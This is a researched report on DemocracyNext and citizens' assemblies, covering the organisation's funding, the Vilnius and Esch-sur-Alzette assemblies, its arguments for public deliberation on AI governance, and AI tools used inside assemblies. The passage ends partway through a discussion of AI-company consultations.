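# DemocracyNext and citizens' assemblies as a way of governing AI

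## What DemocracyNext is, how a citizens' assembly works, and who pays for the organisation

DemocracyNext is a Dutch non-profit organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lottery learn about a public question, discuss it over several days and vote on recommendations. Claudia Chwalisz, a democracy researcher from Toronto, launched it in September 2022 and still leads it. Most of its projects concern ordinary public matters, such as a city's transport or the future of a museum. It also argues that assemblies should help decide how governments and companies build and use artificial intelligence. Separately, it studies the use of AI software in assemblies on any subject.

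### Chwalisz's work at the OECD

From 2018 to 2022 Chwalisz set up and led the work on citizen participation at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies. Her team collected examples of "representative deliberative processes", which include citizens' assemblies and smaller bodies such as citizens' juries, and published the results in 2020 as *Catching the Deliberative Wave*. Ieva Česnulaitytė, who later also worked at DemocracyNext, counted 289 cases dating from 1986 to 2019. According to the OECD's *Executive summary*, just over half were local and 15% were national. It also describes the method as suited to questions that depend on values, involve trade-offs or have long-term consequences. The report recommended that governments consider laws that require an assembly under certain conditions, or that let citizens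 demand one by petition.

The same project produced eleven principles of good practice, which DemocracyNext still applies when it decides whether to take on paid advisory work. Chwalisz sets them out in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*. Under them, a public authority should commit publicly to answering the recommendations, and a team at arm's length from that authority should run the process. Members should match the population and meet for at least four full days. The organisers should publish their materials and disclose who paid. Chwalisz and her colleagues drew the principles from existing practice and earlier standards, then put them to a three-week public consultation and to fourteen reviewers, most of whom organised or studied such processes. The principles record what experienced practitioners agree on. The chapter describes no test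 of whether assemblies that follow them reach better decisions.

Chwalisz also helped design permanent assemblies, standing institutions whose members change. In spring 2018 the parliament of Ostbelgien, the German-speaking community of Belgium, asked the Belgian organisation G1000 how it could make more use of deliberation (G1000, *Proposal for a model of permanent citizen involvement*, 2019). Thirteen experts developed a model in the regional capital, Eupen, and G1000 (2019) listed Chwalisz among them. The parliament voted the model into law in February 2019. The model centres on a Citizens' Council, which began with 24 members who rotate out (Chwalisz, *A New Wave of Deliberative Democracy*, 2019). Temporary assemblies of about 30 people work alongside it. Former assembly members fill the council, and a third of its seats change hands after each assembly (Mehr Demokratie, *When sortition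 becomes an institution*).

Her DemocracyNext staff profile, *Claudia Chwalisz*, also says she helped design the permanent assemblies of Paris and Brussels. The MIT Center for Constructive Communication's page, *Claudia Chwalisz*, repeats this in nearly the same words, so the evidence for her role in those two assemblies is her own account.

### How an assembly works

An assembly has roughly 20 to 200 members and usually meets for at least five or six days over three to six months, according to DemocracyNext's *Policy Plan* (2026). It starts from a mandate, in which an authority sets the question and commits to what it will do with the answer. The authority can be a government or the leaders of an institution such as a museum or a university.

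Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania, held its first citizens' assembly in autumn 2025 with DemocracyNext's support. The municipality asked how it could ensure that residents in every part of the city use public transport, walk or cycle more often. It already planned to cut the share of daily trips made by car to 30% by 2030. DemocracyNext reports that the share was 49% in 2024. Politicians had already set the goal, and the assembly's task was to find ways of reaching it. The city and DemocracyNext commissioned two Vilnius University researchers to evaluate the process. Some participants, facilitators and observers told the researchers that the city was mainly using the assembly to legitimise decisions it was already considering (Bortkevičiūtė and Petronytė-Urbonavičienė, 2026, *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Vilnius Citizens' Assembly*).

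**The lottery.** The authority first sends out random invitations, typically 10,000 to 30,000 according to the City of Esch, and then draws the members by lot from the people who reply. In August 2025 Vilnius posted 13,000 letters to random addresses, spread over the city's districts in proportion to their population, according to the Vilnius Citizens' Assembly's *Vilnius citizens assembly recommendations report*. By early September 731 people, or 5.6%, had registered, compared with an EU average of 2 to 3% given in DemocracyNext's *Notes from Vilnius' first citizens' assembly*.

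The second draw corrects for some groups replying more often than others. Organisers set a target number of seats for each group, so that if a fifth of the city's residents are over 65, about a fifth of the members will be too. A computer program then picks members at random from the people who registered, while meeting all the targets. Organisers in Vilnius set targets for gender, age, nationality, district, social background and usual means of transport, and drew 54 names. Registered residents had on average about a one in fourteen chance of being picked, and those from groups that seldom reply had a better chance.

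Esch-sur-Alzette, a city of 38,000 people in Luxembourg, followed the same procedure in 2026. *Deliberation in Europe's Most Multilingual Country* (MacDonald-Nelson and Terry, 2026) reports that the city's letters went out in five languages and reached more than a quarter of the population. The figures in the official record, *Recommendations & final report* (Anton and Thielen, 2026), are close to those of Vilnius.

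| Stage | Vilnius, 2025 | Esch-sur-Alzette, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Random invitations | 13,000 | 10,000 |
| Registered | 731 (5.6%) | 551 (5.5%) |
| Second draw | 54 people | 40 places |
| Took part | 43 agreed, 39 came at least once | 42 on the final member list, of whom 6 withdrew |

In both cities, more than nine in ten of those invited did not register. Targets can correct for this only on traits that the organisers know and have chosen to balance. Willingness to get involved is not one of them, and this showed in Vilnius, where Bortkevičiūtė and Petronytė-Urbonavičienė found that the share of members who had done voluntary work was 31 percentage points higher than in the Lithuanian population. Drop-out made the imbalance worse. About 30 people attended an average session, only 17 came to all of them, and young people ended up under-represented. The evaluators advise future organisers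 to keep a reserve list, as Esch did.

**Learning and small groups.** Members first hear from experts and from people with a personal stake in the subject. In Vilnius they questioned transport engineers, planners and academics, then spent a day with speakers who included a cyclists' association, a union of people with disabilities and neighbourhood groups. They then held discussions in small groups, led by facilitators whose job is to give everybody a chance to speak and to stay out of the argument. The Vilnius members wrote 67 draft recommendations. A working group of municipal managers commented in writing on whether each draft was clear, lay within the city's powers and fitted its mobility plan, and the members revised their drafts. Esch included a similar review, and its organisers stressed that the administration had no veto.

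The Vilnius assembly met seven times for a total of 45 hours. Nearly half the members (47%) still thought they had too little time for drafting, partly because the organisers had added a second presentation by the city's transport department to the learning phase. Each member received €250, while the City of Esch paid members of its assembly €750 each.

Assemblies usually adopt a recommendation only if a supermajority supports it. In Vilnius, members voted anonymously and adopted 24 recommendations, each of which needed 70% of the votes, not counting abstentions. Esch voted by consent instead, so members could support a proposal, record a minor concern or raise a serious objection. Voting by consent makes the group reconsider a proposal that a few members cannot accept, whereas a supermajority can outvote them.

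The recommendations then go to the authority, which keeps the power to decide. Vilnius promised a plan assigning each recommendation to a department and a budget, with progress reports after three months and after a year. The first report appeared in April 2026. At the end of the process, 66% of members said they understood how the city would use their work, while 31% had no clear opinion.

### Why lottery, deliberation and rotation should help

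DemocracyNext's theory of change starts from what it calls a "triple trust" dilemma, in which people distrust institutions, institutions distrust people, and people distrust one another. Chwalisz and her colleagues attribute much of this distrust to people's lack of real influence over decisions, and they expect trust to grow where people gain influence.

They give a separate reason for each of their three principles. Sortition, the choice of decision makers by lottery, brings in people who don't face re-election and can therefore consider benefits and drawbacks that are decades away. It also produces a more varied group than elections do, and DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* relies on the idea that many diverse people reach better decisions than a more uniform group. Deliberation gives these people the evidence and time to find common ground where public debate is stuck. Rotation,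 the replacement of members at intervals, lets many residents take a turn at representing others and at being represented.

DemocracyNext describes this as a hypothesis, and the Vilnius evaluation supports only some of it. Of the members, 94% felt free to disagree with the group and 91% said the final package reflected their own views. Those answers suggest that the discussion went well, but they do not show that the recommendations were better than what the city's planners would have written alone. Gaining the wider public's trust is harder still. Only 39 of Vilnius's more than 600,000 inhabitants took part, so any effect on the rest depends on their hearing about the assembly and believing what they hear. The organisers limited publicity during the sessions to shield members from pressure, and afterwards struggled to interest the media again.

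This is one reason DemocracyNext considers single assemblies insufficient. It often cites the Belgian writer David Van Reybrouck, who compares a one-off assembly to one healthy meal. A single assembly may improve one decision, but it doesn't change who holds power, and the officials who learned how to run it move on to other work. Permanent assemblies would retain that experience and let far more people take part.

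Citizens' assemblies remain rare. The OECD's database, the best documented count, holds 733 cases from 1979 to 2023, and the OECD's *Innovative public participation* reports that the number on a permanent footing rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023. Newer totals are less certain. DemocracyNext's plan of August 2026 gives approximately 1,000 examples worldwide on one page and more than 700 since 2004 on another, without explaining the difference. Totals also depend heavily on what counts as an assembly. Using a broad definition, researchers in Wuppertal and the association Mehr Demokratie counted over 400 in Germany alone, according to *2025 review* (2026).

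Other supporters of assemblies doubt that a stronger formal link to government is the main thing assemblies need. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's climate convention unfiltered, but his government fully adopted about one in ten. European Democracy Hub's *Getting real about citizens' assemblies* concludes from this that a mandate alone achieves little and that assemblies have to use a wider range of political tactics. But the French convention was a one-off body that relied on a politician's word, so DemocracyNext could answer that it supports the case for permanent assemblies.

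DemocracyNext's long-term aims go beyond advice to elected governments. On its early fundraising page, the organisation wrote that it wanted the new institutions to hold real political power and eventually become the heart of a new democratic system. In its *Impact Report 2025*, it asks, as a thought experiment, what it would take to replace elected bodies with ones chosen by lottery.

### What the organisation does

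DemocracyNext sorts its work under three headings: spreading the ideas, enabling the practice and embedding the power. The first covers advocacy and storytelling, including a network of former assembly members who speak about their experience. The second covers publishing research and manuals, above all the *Assembling an Assembly Guide*, which has had more than 30,000 reads. The third is advising institutions that want to make assemblies permanent.

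DemocracyNext does not run or facilitate assemblies itself, and it asks prospective partners to commit to more than one (*Work with us*). Its Cities Programme trained and advised Vilnius, Esch and Kerewan. In Kerewan, in The Gambia, 30 people from more than 20 villages discussed climate resilience and environmental restoration in their own languages. In Britain, DemocracyNext supported a citizens' jury at Birmingham Museums Trust, the first in a UK museum, and the trust now uses the jury's 20 recommendations in its business planning. An assembly in Deschutes County, Oregon, led to a new local organisation that teaches the method to others. DemocracyNext is also working with Mondragon, a large group of worker cooperatives in the Basque Country, to prepare workplace experiments with lottery and deliberation for 2026 and 2027.

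None of the three cities has yet made its assembly permanent. In Vilnius, officials and organisers have discussed requiring an assembly before the city amends its long-term strategic plan.

### Legal form, board and money

DemocracyNext started on 15 September 2022 without its own legal entity. Open Collective Europe acted as its fiscal sponsor, receiving and holding money on its behalf. In December 2023 it became Stichting DemocracyNext, a Dutch foundation with its seat in The Hague and public-benefit tax status. DemocracyNext's *Foundation Details* lists a board of five. Robbie Stamp chairs it, and Matt Abrams and Michelle Wisson Clements are the other non-executive directors. Chwalisz and Lucy Reid, who is also secretary and treasurer, are the executive directors and run the organisation day to day.

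The start-up money came from a handful of American funders. The sponsor's public ledger shows contributions of €1,167,274 in total:

- National Endowment for Democracy, a grant-maker that the US Congress funds: €373,062
- Rockefeller Foundation: €345,677
- Open Society Foundations, which George Soros founded: €225,285
- One Project, a US non-profit: €96,491

These four provided 89% of the sum. DemocracyNext says it raised about €3 million over its whole first phase, 2022 to 2025, so the ledger covers roughly two fifths of that. The foundation's newer page on the same platform shows total income of €682,839, but the largest contributor that DemocracyNext lists there gave €1,000.

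DemocracyNext's operating income in 2025 was €811,714, of which €743,514, or 92%, came from grants. The rest was other income; the organisation charges for some advice, training and talks. It ended the year with a loss of €22,038. Its *Standard form publication requirement*, which it files as a Dutch charity, shows income of €873,402 in 2024 and reserves of €119,881 at the end of 2025. Those reserves would cover less than two months of spending at the 2025 rate, so the organisation could not easily turn down or lose a major grant. Chwalisz and Sammy McKinney describe the same difficulty across the field in *Scaling Democratic Innovation* (2026), which DemocracyNext published. They write that most organisations that spread assemblies rely on short-term project money and have to protect their autonomy under that pressure, and they recommend grants of five to ten years.

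DemocracyNext's current funders are the Quadrivium Foundation, the Rockefeller Foundation, the V.K. Rasmussen Foundation, the Evens Foundation and anonymous donors. For 2025 it also thanked the National Endowment for Democracy and the Nordic Council of Ministers. Individual gifts can be large for an organisation of this size. One person gave $25,000 during preparations for the Vilnius assembly, according to DemocracyNext's *Thanks to you, the Vilnius citizens' assembly is one step closer*, and the municipality covered some of the organisation's travel costs.

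None of the funders that DemocracyNext names is an AI developer. Other donors are anonymous, and the published accounts give only a single total for grants, so outsiders cannot tell what share these donors provide or whether any of them has a financial interest in AI or another subject on which the organisation takes positions. Anonymity is not evidence that a donor has influenced its work. DemocracyNext has a policy for vetting gifts, and its non-executive directors know more than the public does, but readers have to take its independence from these donors on trust. The OECD principles' rule on disclosing the source of funds applies to each assembly, not to the organisations that advise on it.

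## DemocracyNext's case for citizens' assemblies on AI, and what it has done

DemocracyNext applies its general case for citizens' assemblies to AI. It has made this argument on a web page, in talks and in one short paper. Most of its published work on AI is instead about software that assemblies on any subject might use.

### The argument

DemocracyNext sets out its position on its AI governance page. Chwalisz developed it in late 2025 in an address to the annual conference of FARI, a Brussels institute that works on AI for the common good. The organisation published the main points as DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance*. Put together, the two texts argue as follows:

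1. Many decisions about AI depend on values, and technical expertise cannot settle them.
2. A handful of private companies hold most of the knowledge needed to oversee AI, and they also try to write the rules for it.
3. AI spreads faster than existing institutions respond, so habits form before any public debate takes place.
4. AI affects everybody, but not everybody can take part in every decision.
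5. Therefore a broadly representative group of people, chosen by lottery and given time to learn and deliberate, should help shape how AI is developed and used.

Chwalisz's examples for the first step are facial recognition in schools, predictive policing and automated decisions that shape people's lives. An engineer can measure how often a camera misidentifies a pupil, but the error rate doesn't settle whether a school should monitor its pupils this way. Other questions are more technical, such as whether a safety test would detect a dangerous ability in a new model. An assembly could decide how much risk is acceptable, but it would need experts to estimate the risk.

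That makes the second step a problem for assemblies too. If a few companies hold most of the relevant knowledge, an assembly's organisers will have to get much of their evidence from those companies. An assembly on AI would need independent experts, and possibly a legal right to information that companies keep private. DemocracyNext doesn't explain in either text how an assembly would get these.

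The third step also creates a difficulty, because, as Chwalisz pointed out, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, whereas an assembly takes months. DemocracyNext suggests on its web page that an assembly's slowness may be an advantage, because deliberation could slow things down just enough for decisions to gain legitimacy and take safety into account. In the address, however, Chwalisz said that governing AI is not about slowing innovation. The two statements are compatible if an assembly delays only the decision about a rule while companies keep working. But then AI keeps spreading while the assembly meets, which was the original complaint. A permanent assembly would at least save the months of preparation.

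The first four steps show that the public should have a say, but not why it should come through an assembly chosen by lottery instead of a parliament. DemocracyNext gives two reasons on its web page. Assemblies can avoid the adversarial, win-or-lose habits of ordinary politics, and a lottery lets responsibility for decisions rotate. In its general case for sortition, DemocracyNext adds that members don't face re-election.

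DemocracyNext cites the almost 600 assemblies that the OECD had counted by November 2021 as evidence that the method works. These assemblies covered subjects such as abortion, drug policy, climate change and infrastructure. The comparison with AI is reasonable, since those subjects also mix facts with values, but it provides little evidence of how an assembly would cope when most of the experts work for the companies it is discussing.

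### AI localism

In January 2025 Chwalisz turned to the question of where such assemblies should sit. Her co-author was Stefaan Verhulst, who co-founded The GovLab in New York and The DataTank in Brussels, two organisations that study how data can serve the public. They wrote for the AI Action Summit, a meeting on AI governance in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. (The paper gives its date of first publication as January 2024, evidently a misprint.)

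Several groups were then proposing a global citizens' assembly on AI, with members drawn by lottery from the world's population. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, objected that no public authority at that level could make companies or states follow the assembly's recommendations. International bodies publish rules for AI, such as the OECD's AI Principles, which about 47 countries support, but these rules are general and not binding. Verhulst and Chwalisz added that global exercises tend to produce vague recommendations, citing an earlier global assembly on climate change.

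They recommended "AI localism" instead, which means governing AI mainly through cities, regions and other bodies close to where people use it. Verhulst and Chwalisz claim four benefits for involving the public at this level:

- **Knowledge of the context.** AI in a hospital, a school or a transport system has different effects in different places, and people in those places may hold different values.
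- **Trust.** People can see decisions that are made nearby and can influence them.
- **A social licence.** This is a community's informal consent to a technology. A company or authority cannot get it just by obeying the law, and has to keep earning it.
- **Informed and legitimate decisions.** Regional citizens' assemblies would work with experts and officials over several rounds, so that residents help to design both the policies and the AI systems.

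In the FARI address, Chwalisz gave a slightly different list, replacing the social licence with the ability to test rules and adapt them quickly. This would help with the problem of speed.

The paper's main evidence is a GovLab database of 153 examples of AI localism, which shows that local and regional authorities are already acting on AI. But according to DemocracyNext, the category includes measures such as municipal assessments of algorithms, which officials can carry out without an assembly. Verhulst and Chwalisz also don't link individual cases to specific benefits, so the four benefits remain plausible expectations.

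The paper ends with four proposals, which its authors offered as better uses for money that might otherwise go to a single global assembly:

- **Local and regional AI assemblies.** A government could ask one what rules should apply to AI in healthcare. A university could ask how students and teachers should use generative AI. Belgium had already tried something similar at national level.
- **Assemblies for EU policy.** Either several countries would hold assemblies on the same question, or the EU would hold one for all its members.
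- **Capacity building.** Local people and officials would receive training in how AI works, its ethics and the ways of governing it.
- **Local data governance.** Communities would set terms for the use of their data that fit local law and customs and still work with global standards. The model here is an experiment by Serpentine, a London arts institution, in the collective governance of a set of choral recordings for AI.

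Chwalisz expanded on the last proposal at FARI. Drawing on Verhulst's work, she argued that AI companies had taken advantage of openly published data, and that institutions were now putting their material behind paywalls in response. She proposed a data commons, in which contributors would share in the benefits and have a say in who gets access.

Localism has its own enforcement problem, because a city can decide whether its schools use a chatbot but not how a company trains the model behind it. Nearly all the paper's examples concern the use of AI, whereas DemocracyNext also wants assemblies to shape its development. A local authority has the power to follow an assembly's advice but isn't obliged to, as Vilnius shows. The proposal for EU assemblies, the least local of the four, largely avoids the first problem because the EU can pass binding law for a market of 27 countries.

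In *AI Localism*, Verhulst and Chwalisz kept a role for global governance, describing a system with several layers in which global rules would build on local deliberation. But their newsletter introducing the paper presented it as an alternative to a global citizens' assembly, and Chwalisz was still recommending localism over globalism in late 2025.

### A global assembly with the force of EU law

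DemocracyNext had changed its emphasis by 2 October 2026, when it published a newsletter, *Citizens need to power Europe's future*, and announced it on its home page, *Another Democratic Future is Possible*. In the announcement, DemocracyNext said the EU can enable new democratic institutions in European countries, create a European Citizens' Assembly as a fourth branch of government, and support deliberation on AI by "legally enforcing the Global Citizens' Assembly on AI".

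The second of these ideas is older. In 2023 Chwalisz co-wrote DemocracyNext's *The European Citizens' Assembly*, a design for a body that would share power with the EU's other institutions. The EU already consults people chosen by lottery, but in a more limited role. In November 2026 a panel of about 150 people from all 27 member states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on strengthening democracy, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* (2026). AI was one of many subjects the panel discussed over its three sessions.

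The proposal for a global assembly looks like a reversal of the 2025 paper, since DemocracyNext now wants the EU to back the kind of body that Verhulst and Chwalisz advised against. It may also answer their objection that no authority had the power to enforce a global assembly's conclusions, because the EU could enforce them within its own territory. If so, DemocracyNext still holds that an assembly needs real power behind it, but has changed its mind about where that power could come from. This is an inference from the wording of the announcement, which does not mention the earlier paper.

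"Legally enforcing" could mean that the EU merely obliges the Commission to reply to the assembly's recommendations, or that it turns them into rules for every company that sells AI in Europe. The second would be a much larger step, and it raises a question of legitimacy. If seats followed world population, only about one member in twenty would come from the EU, yet the rules would bind Europeans first. People elsewhere would have helped to write them with no assurance that their own governments would apply them.

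EU backing would not resolve the other problems raised in the 2025 critique either. A global assembly could still produce recommendations too general to implement, and it would still compete with local assemblies for money. Supporters of a global process sometimes want to combine the levels. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published in Noema, favors a process that runs in as many countries as possible and ends in a global assembly, but only if there are a few years to carry it out, and it warns that there may not be.

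### Proposals and projects

DemocracyNext has done much less to put any of this into practice. In May 2026, its AI governance page still said that it had no active project on these questions and invited partners and supporters to get in touch. That text may be out of date, since it relies on the OECD's count from 2021. But the home page also showed little sign of such work in October 2026. Of the eight recent papers listed there, two concern the use of AI in deliberation, and none has a title about an assembly on AI.

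Money may be part of the explanation. DemocracyNext has such small reserves that it could hardly pay for an assembly itself, and after the FARI address it again asked for partners and support for its work on AI governance. It also needs an authority willing to give an assembly a mandate. Vilnius and Esch could commission assemblies on matters within their own powers, but for one on the development of AI models, DemocracyNext would have to persuade a national government, the EU or a company.

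### AI tools inside assemblies

The organisation has done more work on using AI to support deliberation. It has run a lab on this with MIT, where Chwalisz advises the Center for Constructive Communication. With the AI & Democracy Foundation, it also convenes the Deliberation & Technology (DelibTech) Network, where people who run assemblies compare experiences with people who build software for them. Chwalisz leads the network with Sammy McKinney, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge and a fellow at DemocracyNext.

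In their first paper on the subject, *Five Dimensions of Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2025), McKinney and Chwalisz respond to the common claim that AI will allow deliberation "at scale". They argue that this phrase covers five different aims, and that AI is useful for only some of them.

To include more people in a single process, an organiser could use AI facilitators to lead many small groups at once, or software to sort contributions from the wider public for the assembly to consider. Machine translation would help assemblies deliberate at higher levels of government, including the global level. To increase the number of assemblies, DemocracyNext planned an "Assembly Assistant" that would turn its guide into an AI tool for drafting invitation letters and procurement documents. AI has less to offer where the aim is more influence on decisions, since that depends on persuading politicians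 and officials one conversation at a time. The fifth aim is better deliberation within the group.

The second paper, *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), takes up this last aim. It argues that an assembly should both produce recommendations and leave its members better at deliberating. It compares the skills of deliberation to muscles, which grow with exercise and weaken without it.

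Chwalisz and colleagues take their test for AI tools from the scientist David Krakauer. A tool is complementary if people keep the underlying ability when they lose the tool. For example, people who train with an abacus remain good at arithmetic without it. A tool is competitive if the ability declines once the tool is gone. They apply this test to seven abilities, and the table gives some of their examples.

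| Ability | Use of AI that would replace it | Use of AI that could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection | A chatbot infers a member's opinion from demographic data | Prompts ask members to set out their own values |
| Reasoning | AI weighs the competing arguments | AI turns long briefing papers into podcasts or videos |
| Dialogue | AI writes a member's contribution | Live translation lets members hear one another's reasons |
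| Vulnerability | Software softens harsh remarks | AI points out a strong objection that the group has passed over |
| Collaboration | AI tells the group what it has concluded | Members revise a first summary that a facilitator has checked |
| Imagination | AI supplies the visions of the future | AI finds earlier attempts at similar problems |
| Facilitation | AI decides who speaks and when | AI takes the transcript while the facilitator attends to the group |

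Summarising a group's discussion shows how the test works. Sorting dozens of comments into themes takes hours, so an organiser may be tempted to give the transcripts to a language model and present the result to members as what they said. Members then no longer have to work out together where they agree. A facilitator told a DelibTech meeting in May 2026 that this sorting was "the heart of the process", and others had noticed groups lose energy when AI took it over.

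The Esch assembly used AI summaries differently. Its members deliberated in seven languages, and at the end of the day each received a summary in their own language that a facilitator had reviewed. Chwalisz and colleagues count this use as complementary because it gave people who did not share a language a common text to discuss and correct. They acknowledge that even a first draft does some of the members' work for them, but consider the tradeoff worthwhile in some circumstances.

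By Krakauer's standard, however, the Esch example is incomplete. To apply his test, researchers would have to have some members use the tool and others not, then compare how well they reach a shared judgement without it. Chwalisz and colleagues acknowledge that few tools have been tested this way and that they classify most of them by reasoning. They do cite an experiment in which people who had used AI for about ten minutes on mathematics and reading tasks then did worse without it. That supports their concern about individual skills, but it doesn't show what happens to a group that deliberates over several days. The software in Esch also came from Dembrane, whose chief executive, Jorim Theuns, is one of the paper's four authors. The paper discloses his role, but an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

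DemocracyNext became more sceptical of some tools between the two papers. One was the Habermas Machine, an AI system that collects people's opinions and writes statements that most of them can accept, without them talking to one another. In 2025 McKinney and Chwalisz thought it stretched the meaning of deliberation, but wanted to explore how assemblies could combine it with meetings in person. A year later Chwalisz and colleagues doubted that it should be called deliberation at all. They also treated replacing human facilitators as a loss, whereas McKinney and Chwalisz had thought it might allow many more people to take part.

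They leave open the hard question of whether an assembly should use a tool that leads to a better recommendation, but one that members understand and could not have written themselves. If the assembly's main purpose is to strengthen democratic skills, organisers should probably refuse the tool. But if it has to advise on an urgent matter, as DemocracyNext considers AI to be, the better recommendation may matter more than building those skills.

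Chwalisz and colleagues also warn that AI tools could damage trust in an assembly if the public already distrusts the technology. The risk would be greater in an assembly about AI, whose members might rely on summaries from a model made by one of the companies they were discussing.

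## Other views of how the public should have a say over AI

DemocracyNext prefers local and regional assemblies, but some supporters of public deliberation on AI would rather work at the global level, including two people close to the organisation. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, sits on DemocracyNext's International Advisory Council. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, named DemocracyNext among the bodies she was advising in 2023.

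### A global citizens' assembly

That year they made a first proposal with Andrew Sorota, a researcher at the philanthropic initiative Schmidt Futures. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) called on the United Nations to commission a global assembly on AI. The assembly would agree on limits for the technology and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development, while local assemblies would work out policies to suit each place. The UN would leave others, including former members of citizens' assemblies, to design and run the process.

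In September 2026, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposed a different role for the assembly. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had just called for AI models to improve more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed within hours. Both promised independent evaluators the kind of access to their systems that employees have. Landemore and Tang explained that the race would continue anyway, because the labs are competing with one another and the United States is competing with China. American labs and officials use the competition with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

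Landemore and Tang compare both races to a "stag hunt" from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. Similarly, a lab or a country would prefer a shared slowdown to a temporary lead that might end in disaster, but it would slow down only if it trusted its rivals to do the same.

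Some invented numbers show how much depends on this comparison. They stand for how good each outcome is for one lab.

| The lab's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, slowing down is the better choice once the lab is more than 75% sure that its rival will do the same, because 75% of 4 is 3. Better information about the rival can therefore end the race. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so trust alone is never enough to end the race.

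Landemore and Tang conclude that the labs and governments need "verification and a witness that is credible to all parties". The evaluators could provide some of the verification. But the labs engage them and set the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival lab has little reason to rely on their findings, and a rival government has even less. The witness would be a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of the labs and national governments.

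In an interview with Japanese television, summarized in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang said that safe uses of AI, such as translation, should keep accelerating. Tang also said that these uses should get the computing power meant for systems that people understand less well than rockets.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that governments see the race as a stag hunt. President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown that same month, saying "whoever wins AI, wins", as Hendrix reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (2026). Someone who believes this would rather lead a rival than slow down together, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. A witness could still be useful then, but only if the side that broke its word also faced some penalty.

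It is also unclear what an assembly would add to the work of better evaluators. Its members would have to rely on technical reports to know whether a lab was keeping to an agreed pace. One advantage of the lottery is that no lab or government could pick the members. But Beijing and Washington would still have to trust whoever ran the lottery and chose the experts, and members from some countries might not feel free to contradict their own government. An inspectorate set up by treaty might monitor labs equally well.

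DemocracyNext's earlier objections only partly apply. Verhulst and Chwalisz argued that nobody could enforce a global assembly's recommendations, but this matters less if the assembly's main task is to give rivals a reason to trust each other. Their complaint that global exercises produce vague results matters more, because an assembly acting as a witness has to say clearly whether a lab has kept its promise. DemocracyNext called for EU backing for a global assembly nine days after the essay appeared, so Landemore and Tang's view may have gained ground within the organisation.

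Other campaigners want to connect many kinds of deliberation. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, set out five designs for global deliberation on AI in a 2024 report. It is now the interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. In July 2026 the campaign launched a report and sent recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to organise their own assemblies. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* says in its summary that decisions about AI will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless the people affected help shape them.

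The campaign combines the local work that DemocracyNext recommends with the global forum that its 2025 paper advised against. The campaign's website names about 30 supporters. DemocracyNext is not one of them, but the list includes The DataTank, which Verhulst co-founded, and the AI & Democracy Foundation, DemocracyNext's partner in the DelibTech Network.

### Consultation through the AI companies

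A month before her essay with Tang, Landemore published a plan in Noema that starts with the AI companies, in case there is no time for the worldwide assemblies she would prefer. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI had reached similar numbers. No government or international body has ever been in two-way contact with so many people at once. Landemore wrote that "the infrastructure to ask hundreds of millions of people" already exists, and that they could all answer the same question in the same week.

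Her plan has three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the one before:

1. **A global consultation.** AI models ask people what they want from the technology, what it should never do and who should govern it. Within months, the models turn the answers into a short draft "constitution" for AI, with results broken down by region to show where people disagree.
2. **A global deliberation online.** Participants discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
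3. **Assemblies in every country.** Over several years, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, change or replace the text.

If AI advances as quickly as some forecasters expect, the world would at least have the first draft. The constitution would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite against violators. Countries that refused to take part might also lose access to joint safety research or favourable terms for buying chips.

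Landemore acknowledges that the people who answered might not represent humanity, which would limit the first draft's legitimacy, and that the models summarising the answers have biases of their own. She cites an investigation by The Economist that compared 25 leading models with survey respondents in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's. She therefore proposes that models from several companies work on the draft together, leaving a record of their disagreements for others to check, although a small number of companies would still control all the models.

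She answers the worry about legitimacy by pointing out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding the documents. But those corrections took generations, and she would start with the companies because time may be short. If AI develops as fast as she fears, there may be no time to correct an unrepresentative first draft.

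Nathan Gardels endorsed Landemore's plan and pointed out, in *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, that California already runs something like the second tier. The state's platform, Engaged California, uses AI to support a public deliberation on how AI affects work and society. Gardels is the editor-in-chief of Noema, which also published the plan, so his support is not independent.

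In her FARI address in late 2025, a summary of which DemocracyNext published, Chwalisz had raised three objections to consultations run by AI companies. She was speaking about earlier experiments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but her objections are also a good test of Landemore's plan.

**The companies set the agenda.** Chwalisz said that companies often exclude key questions. A company might ask how its chatbot should discuss politics, but not whether it should release the chatbot. Landemore's questions are much broader and include who should govern AI. However, she doesn't say who would write their final wording, and the companies would control the software used to ask the questions and summarise the answers.

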